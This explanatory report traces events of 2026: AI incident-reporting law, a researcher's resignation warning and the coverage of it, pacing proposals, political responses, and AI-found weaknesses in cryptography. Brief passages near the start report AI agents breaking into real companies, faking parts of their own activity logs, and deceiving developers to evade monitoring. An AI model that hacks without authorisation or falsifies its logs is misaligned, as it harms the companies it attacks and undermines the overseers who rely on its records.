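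The law defines an incident narrowly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

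At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report, published 16 days later, described agents faking parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The faked logs strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, though the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the requirement is circular, because officials need a report to judge how dangerous an incident was, but the law requires the report only if the incident was dangerous enough.

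The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had triggered California's SB 53. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local that his stricter 2024 bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. Wiener was then running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but the 2024 bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

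New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to the state and a new state office would publish annual reports. The act does not take effect until January 2027, so none of these disclosures could have been made under it.

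The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and possible fixes to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report "without undue delay", and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

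A European Commission official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official did not say whether the companies had filed formal reports. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine such companies on August 2.

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed a formal report about the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived. The incident took place in the spring and became public in September, so without that date outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly or only after other people had found the posts.

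## A researcher's resignation reaches Washington, September to November 2026

The break-ins of the summer gave politicians a reason to write to AI companies. The warning that then drew the most attention came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images and code. Within a week, senators from both parties had responded, four chief executives had called for slower AI development and President Trump had dismissed the fear of extinction. Some of this was already under way when Coxon posted, so his resignation did not cause all of it.

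### The first week

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, publishing an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, according to The Stanford Review. *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Journal's story, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. Many later accounts left out this point.

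The thread had seven posts. In the first, Coxon announced his resignation and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. In the second, he predicted systems that could soon "hack anything". In the third, he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives express this fear only in private. In the next two, he explained why they carry on, writing that those at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, and argued that a private company should not take such a gamble. In the sixth, he was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American companies more feasible, though avoiding a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. In the last, he urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

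Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon within hours. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. On September 9 several members of Congress reacted, and Coxon gave more interviews. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Trump made his "hoax" remark on September 14.

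The first post's view count rose fastest at the start. It was over 115 million on September 9, according to Axios, and over 150 million on September 10, according to Forlini (2026). *I Agree With Jacob*, by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), gives 169 million for the morning of September 13. About two thirds of those views came by the end of the first full day.

One user can view a post several times, so a post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) at first refers correctly to views but later to "over 100 million accounts on X". Another common mistake was to attach the count to the wrong statement. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reported that the warning that AI could "kill us all" had drawn more than 170 million views, but that count was for the first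 post and the warning was in the third. Nobody seems to have published figures for the other posts, so it is unclear how many people read as far as the extinction claim, let alone Coxon's hopes for an agreement.

### "Extinction by 2030"

International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* ended its headline with "By 2030", and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) used the same date. Both headlines kept some uncertainty, one with "could" and the other with "potential", and 2030 is a fair reading of "the end of the decade". But they presented the forecast as Coxon's own, when he had reported what the people building AI think. This matters less than it might, because he told the Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, so he plainly shared much of the fear.

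Mixing up Coxon's date with Hubinger's was a bigger mistake. Hubinger's estimate covered "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of paddo's post gives his estimate of extinction as "over 10% this decade", which leaves less than four years, although the body of the post quotes him correctly. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave a third version, writing that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within the next few years.

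Hubinger also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk. He was worried about future superintelligence, especially if it could improve itself. International Business Times reported this several paragraphs below its headline, but paddo and Lichtenberg did not mention it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) even said that "Hubinger didn't hedge". Someone who heard only the 10 percent figure could easily have thought that he was worried about the chatbots people already used.

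Some coverage also dropped smaller qualifying words. Hubinger had written that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted this accurately, then restated it as having no plan and not being "on a path to finding one", without the "yet" or the "clearly". The article also called Hubinger's statement "unprompted", although it was a reply to Coxon. Stanciuc was more careful with Coxon's argument, noting that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly", unless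 he considered the racing itself irresponsible.

The remedy was the part of the warning that news coverage left out most often. Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question", what people should do. Coxon's answer was thin, but his sixth post did mention agreements between companies and a temporary ban. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed what appears to be the whole thread in translation, so its readers could see these proposals, but its headline, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, was about an AI confession that "freezes the blood".

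Some coverage was calmer. PBS's headline, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), includes neither a date nor the word "extinction". By contrast, OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, although no AI system had done anything in this case. Anyone who counts entries in such a database to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous will also count some warnings.

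### The letter that 1,100 people signed

Six weeks earlier, a much larger group of insiders had issued a warning that drew much less attention. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all employees of companies that build advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was one of them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi called it the most important open letter in years and reported that a day later it had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

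The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's dramatic headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), omitted this condition, and the story began by claiming that staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

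There is no exact way to compare how much attention the two warnings got, since one was a web page and the other a post with a public counter. But hardly anyone disputes that Coxon got more, and people have offered several explanations. The table compares the two warnings.

| | July letter | Coxon's thread |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | More than 1,100 employees, some of them famous | One researcher whom few people had heard of |
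| Personal cost | Probably small, since two major employers endorsed the letter | His job and his Anthropic shares |
| Recent incidents | One week after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement | After several more disclosures |
| Agreement from insiders | The signatures themselves | Public replies, one with a probability |
| Preparation | Help from two nonprofits | A newspaper interview and advice from AI safety advocates |
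| Main message | A good future is "not guaranteed" | AI "could kill us all" |

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it harder to call the thread an advertisement for the company. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but a slowdown could make that less valuable. The timing of his move to Anthropic is uncertain. Axios reports that he spent four months there, but International Business Times says he was at OpenAI until July, which would mean that he spent at most ten weeks at Anthropic and that his shares were further from vesting.

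What he gave up can't explain much of the early spread, however. The first post had already passed 100 million views when Axios reported on the equity. Readers knew from the first line that he had resigned, but Jan Leike had also resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026, and their posts drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's.

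The warning may have spread partly because it came from one named person. Readers can picture a young man walking out of an office more easily than a list of 1,134 names. But Leike and Sharma were named individuals too, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, was far better known than any of the three, so a named person may help a warning spread without being enough.

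Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that events during the year had made the public more receptive to warnings about AI than it had been to earlier ones. He mentions the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Lichtenberg adds the backlash against data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view only in February and March 2026, so Hinton and Leike could not draw on that anger when they gave their warnings.

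The data centres help explain why 2026 differed from 2024, but people already disliked them in July, so they don't explain why September was different. The incidents are probably the best explanation for the timing, though nobody has tested this. When the letter came out, the public knew about one serious break-in. By September 8, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported another, and outside reviewers had described hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together.

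For paddo, the replies from Coxon's colleagues matter most. Earlier critics met with silence from their former employers, paddo writes, but this time people inside the company replied and agreed. Fortune (2026) also stressed that two current employees, Hubinger and Marks, had confirmed some of Coxon's claims. Hubinger replied early enough to have influenced the spread of those claims.

Some of the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, though. Both paddo and Lichtenberg present Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as an Anthropic researcher. But he had left the company in late August, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile, and had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school. The blogger also counts a call for "extreme caution" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,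 among the confirmations. Reporter.gr's summary of the Journal's original story quotes the same words from something already published, so Pachocki probably wrote them before the thread existed.

The July letter had far more agreement behind it, including from two companies, so if insiders' support were enough, the letter should have spread further. Hubinger added a probability of everyone dying, stated plainly by someone whose job is to prevent it.

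Coxon's wording may help explain the warning's reach, a possibility that both paddo and Lichtenberg pass over too quickly. They argue that the message cannot account for the reach because others had already delivered it, and Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical". But the line they quote from Leike, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about priorities. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once, not only AI. Coxon described a belief that AI could kill everyone within a stated time. Lambert writes that "fear sells", and the founders of the amplification framework likewise listed drama among the properties that make people react strongly.

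**Preparation.** Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted, according to The Stanford Review. Hardly anyone could have found the thread by chance, so the Journal's story and the first few reposts must have mattered a great deal. But the July letter also had organisers and press coverage. Preparation can get a message to its first readers without making the next hundred million people care about it.

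Luck could also have contributed. Lichtenberg cites the economists' idea of an information cascade, in which people copy a belief because so many others seem to hold it, instead of relying on their own judgement. Small accidents, such as who reposts first, can then decide which of several similar messages spreads widely. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't indicate whether Coxon was right. Because this is a single case, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed. Researchers could test the effect of the colleagues' agreement by showing people the same warning with and without the replies.

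### Was it a campaign?

Within two days, critics were arguing that advocates had orchestrated the resignation. Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". In October, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the fullest version of the argument, calling the resignation a "premeditated media run" by effective altruists.

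Some of the evidence is solid. The Journal had an 18-minute lead, and three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a nonprofit that had supported the July letter, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who publishes AI forecasts. According to Asianet Newsable, the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, was working with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires had seen an email in which the firm tried to book an interview with him on September 9.

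When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon replied, "Not at all." But the Journal's profile reports that he made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and from members of the AI safety community, who went on to promote his statements. He may have thought Baier was asking who had put him up to it, but his answer was still misleading if the Pirate Wires report is right.

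None of this makes the warning insincere. People with something to say often call a newspaper first, and the firm's email is about interviews after the thread, not about writing it. DEY.'s clients have ranged from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, to the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, so its involvement does not indicate any one ideology. Pirate Wires did not challenge what Coxon wrote about the risk.

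Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes further, portraying Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry and chose when to speak out, although Goertzel grants that the fear seems heartfelt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) Coxon did read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later moved in London's rationalist circles, where many people worry about AI. But a former OpenAI colleague remembered a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon also stayed in pretraining after a friend tried to talk him out of it because it might be dangerous, which is odd behaviour for someone planning an exposé.

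The Stanford Review's larger claim is even weaker. It treats the Hugging Face break-in, the July letter, the outside review of the break-in, the resignation and Amodei's essay as parts of a plan. No advocacy group arranged for OpenAI's agents to attack another company, and Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were. The evidence better fits Lambert's description of "opportunistic media coordination" that nobody, including Coxon, expected to go so far.

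### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. More capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

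His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law might get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

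Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips, which makes it harder to persuade the Chinese government to accept the third step.

This essay also changed as news outlets retold it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the Hugging Face attack as the work of an agent "deployed in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Hugging Face was the victim of the attack. The error may come from OpenAI's July announcement that the two companies had "partnered" to deal with the incident.

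Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo therefore saw Amodei's agreement as a way of staying in control that "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh on one point, because Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right."

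The resignation thread may have affected when Amodei published his essay more than what he thought. The essay came four days after the resignation, and the thread had made the subject hard to avoid. But Amodei had signed the July letter and dated his change of mind to "the last few months". Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

Critics immediately repeated the charge that such warnings are marketing. Anthropic had filed draft papers for selling shares to the public, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of the essay. This charge is weaker against a specific limit than against vague talk of danger, because investors are unlikely to reward a chief executive for promising to improve the product more slowly. According to the Journal's profile, Jensen Huang, whose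 company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang also has a commercial interest, since a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", repeating a charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier.

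The charge has some merit. If the leaders agree to limit progress, nobody may be allowed to overtake them, and large companies can afford compliance staff that small ones cannot. The waiting period, however, holds back whoever has the strongest model and gives rivals time to catch up. Whether the whole package would protect Anthropic depends on details such as which companies it covers. Those who fear AI more than Amodei does were not satisfied either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even the standards Anthropic holds up as the best "woefully inadequate".

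### What Congress did with the thread

Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, is the clearest case of a legislator who read the original thread. "I read that whole tweet thread", he said on the television programme *The View* on September 9, and called it "highly concerning". He recalled that Musk had once told him the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent. So the idea was not new to him, though he had spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

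Other members of Congress used the thread to argue for measures they already supported. Representative Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Bill, which he had introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, cited a poll in favour of a pause. Representative Lori Trahan cited the resignations and "powerful AI models" that were "breaking out of their labs", and said Congress should act. The Stanford Review counted 27 members who reposted the thread.

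On September 12 The News International gave Coxon credit for much more. It reported that the thread had brought Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune together behind one bill, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had not done. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. The article's only evidence that the thread united the senators is the order of events. But four days is very little time for three senators to negotiate a bill, and International Business Times reported that Cruz had been working on AI legislation before the resignation.

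The thread may still have helped these bills. It gave members a reason to talk about them on television and perhaps made it safer for a Republican to sound worried. Evidence of a larger effect would be a member who changed position, a bill whose text changed after September 8, or a vote that went differently. The News International counted more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress, none of which became law. No federal statute appears to have resulted from the September reactions by early December either.

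### Trump and Burnham

President Trump initially dismissed the warnings, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. That same week he said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, according to the Journal's profile. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China also dismissed the American executives' concerns, calling them "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

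Over the next two months Trump's tone softened. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he acknowledged that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

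These statements can be reconciled, because the "hoax" was the idea of AI destroying humanity, and someone can reject that while accepting that AI helps hackers. Trump's view of China and his dislike of strict rules barely changed, but he became more willing to talk about AI's dangers as something for the government to manage, and he set up a body to do it. Coxon may have contributed to that change, as may the break-ins, growing public worry about AI in September, or the November elections. Trump has not said which of them influenced him.

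Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of the thread, a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence, and that a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" models. On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI and warned that it might soon start improving itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and incident reporting.

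Self-improving AI was also Coxon's main fear, but nearly three months had passed, and Amodei and many others had since expressed the same fear. Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted the international principles first.

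## The cryptography warning of November and December 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his warning publicly on X. OpenAI and Anthropic privately gave US officials another warning, that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The public heard about this in fragments, first through rumours in late November, then from government agencies, and on December 5 from the companies, which did not name the affected algorithms.

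### What cryptography protects

Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also lets a computer check who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. Bank payments, private chats and software updates depend on it.

Much of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. The RSA system, which dates from the 1970s, uses multiplication. Anyone can work out that 61 × 53 = 3,233, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes more work. RSA-2048, a common version, uses numbers of about 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor one in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin uses for its signatures, relies on a different hard problem.

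A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. A post-quantum standard is an approved method based on other mathematics, which experts expect to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. One reason to switch early, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), is that an adversary can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later.

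The advice to switch was therefore old. At the start of October, the NSA (National Security Agency), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had announced new measures for the switch in response to quantum computing. The new element was the threat from AI, though AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) had already argued in September that AI might break public-key encryption by solving the mathematics behind it.

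| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed | OpenAI and Anthropic report weaknesses to the US government | That there was anything to know |
| November 24–27 | Computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes about rumours | Whether they were true, and which systems they concerned |
| November 28 | The Guardian reports an undisclosed "bombshell" | The same |
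| November 30 | Anthropic publishes research on post-quantum mathematics | Whether this was the bombshell |
| December 2 | The NSA says AI companies have disclosed discoveries, and eight technology companies back a faster switch | Which companies had made them, and which algorithms they affected |
| December 3 | Britain's cybersecurity agency calls the discovery new and valid | Which algorithms, and how practical an attack would be |
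| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that the findings are theirs | The algorithms, the methods and the dates |

### A confident claim and a doubtful one

On November 24, Aaronson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the labs were holding at least one cryptographic bombshell. He was much less confident about what it was, and warned that word of mouth might have distorted what he had heard. He later added that what he was nearly sure of fell far short of fast factoring, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

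Some retellings attached the confidence to the wrong claim. The newsletter writer seemorerocks, in *AI LABS MAY ALREADY KNOW HOW TO BREAK THE ENCRYPTION*, put "that protects your bank" in the headline and added that a top computer scientist was "almost certain". The post itself separated the two claims correctly, then advised readers to keep cash or precious metals. The rumour also became more specific. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* quoted the technology chief of Ledger, who had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a problem used in post-quantum encryption). The article added that nobody had confirmed any of them.

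The Guardian brought the story to a much larger audience on Saturday, November 28. According to TechCentral.ie, the newspaper reported that AI companies were withholding a major finding that could disrupt the security of banks and governments "in as soon as a few months". But the experts it consulted also thought AI might have proved that there is no shortcut for breaking encryption, which would be good news. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told the newspaper that a mathematical breakthrough would not necessarily cause chaos the next day, according to ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי*.

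In ynet's Hebrew account, Aaronson told the Guardian of "well-founded rumours". *AI laboratories may be sitting on "bombshell" revelations capable of triggering chaos*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, has "confirmed rumors" instead. A translator probably made the change, but it matters because it presents the rumours as fact when nobody had yet confirmed anything.

With so little information available, people treated the companies' silence as evidence. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy asked on BBC radio why nobody was talking about the problem behind encryption, and suggested that someone might already have solved it. Griffin noted in *The technology that keeps the whole internet safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic had published on a huge range of unsolved problems but very little on encryption. He acknowledged that this could be a coincidence, or that the companies might have avoided such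 problems because they considered them too dangerous.

Du Sautoy's suspicion was reasonable, and the later statements partly support it. But people cannot tell from silence *what* someone has found. Most people who guessed chose RSA, the best-known system.

Policymakers heard the rumours before any official statement became public. Griffin reports that someone asked the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, whether he knew of AI systems that could break encryption. Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman on AI, put a written question to the British government about the security of its own systems.

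### The published result and the secret one

On November 27 Aaronson wrote that the labs would soon publish an important theoretical advance in codebreaking that posed no imminent danger to systems in use. He distinguished this from rumours of more dangerous findings, about which he had no specific information. He later complained that headlines on X had exaggerated what he wrote.

Three days later, Anthropic published research by an unreleased Claude model on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. This was probably the advance Aaronson had in mind, and it may explain the Ring-LWE rumour, since Ring-LWE is a lattice problem. Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* reported that Anthropic had shown the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2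 to start post-quantum migration* reported that the panel found the attack fell far short of compromising the standards.

When the NSA issued its warning on December 2, several outlets linked it to this research. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* listed the lattice work among the advances the NSA had cited. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* described the work under the heading "What prompted the warning".

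That reading made little sense, because the lattice research had slightly lowered confidence in the new standards, and the NSA was telling people to adopt them faster. The investor Nic Carter noticed the problem, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). He guessed that a lab might have found a faster way to factor numbers or solve a related problem on ordinary computers, but he also thought the NSA might simply be worried about lattices.

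On December 2, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers. The official would not name the companies, according to the Journal's story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Readers of other outlets did not learn that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers until OpenAI and Anthropic wrote so on December 5.

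### "Significant" but not "immediate"

The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a calmer message, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which said the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

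ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement between the US government and "its own NSA", although the NSA had put its name to both statements. It also quotes the security researcher Steve Povolny, who thought the two statements were "answering different questions". Suppose a spy copies a diplomatic message today that must stay secret until 2040, and learns how to decrypt it in 2031. The threat is not immediate, but the secret still comes out nine years too early. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, and the public could not find out whether officials had chosen it for that reason.

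Some readers looked for clues in the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove many algorithms. Sen points out that the guidance did not call any of them broken, and that none is currently approved for these networks anyway. The guidance also suggested a larger version of RSA, with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. That counts a little against the rumour of fast factoring, because a truly fast method would break the larger version too. But the NSA might have left old advice in place to avoid giving anything away.

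Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Apple, published a short open letter that day supporting a faster switch. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported this as a warning that the encryption protecting the internet was "no longer safe". The companies had asked organisations to replace it "as soon as possible", which they could have done even if it was still safe enough for now.

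Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, added considerably to the concern without giving any details. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote. "Yes, it's a big deal." He also said there were worse things than cracking RSA-2048, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*. Prince's posts were useful evidence that someone outside the AI labs had heard the details and taken them seriously, but they also left people to imagine what could be worse. The blogger put off full coverage until the situation was clearer, but told readers to upgrade in the meantime.

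### Britain's confirmation

On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, but he would not describe it. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he also said that 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. The Record reported that the US had briefed the agency.

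Britain kept its deadlines of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, advised a "measured approach" for most users. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called 2031 too late and said that privacy "may disappear". She had the same public information as everyone else, but less reason than Whitehouse to sound calm.

### The companies' own account

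OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement on Saturday, December 5. They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had moved up their own systems' switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

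The companies had also consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Because the agencies and the companies had prepared their messages together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the claim that the companies told the government "promptly", or judge how long the public went without a warning.

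Axios saw the statement partly as an attempt to calm fears, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. The statement corrected the main error then circulating, which concerned lattices, but did not settle the question about RSA.

### Bitcoin and RSA-2048

The cryptocurrency news site Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price. It also said the Financial Times had reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048. That news was reassuring, so it is unlikely to have caused the fall.

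A columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that Bitcoin "fell pointlessly on the news", after listing the Guardian story, the NSA's warning and the companies' letter. That order is consistent with the warnings causing the fall, but the column gives no times or prices, and Bitcoin often falls for other reasons. Testing the connection would require comparing hourly prices with the time of each announcement. Even then, the effect of the official warning would be hard to separate from that of a week of rumours, because investors who believed Aaronson could have sold before December 2.

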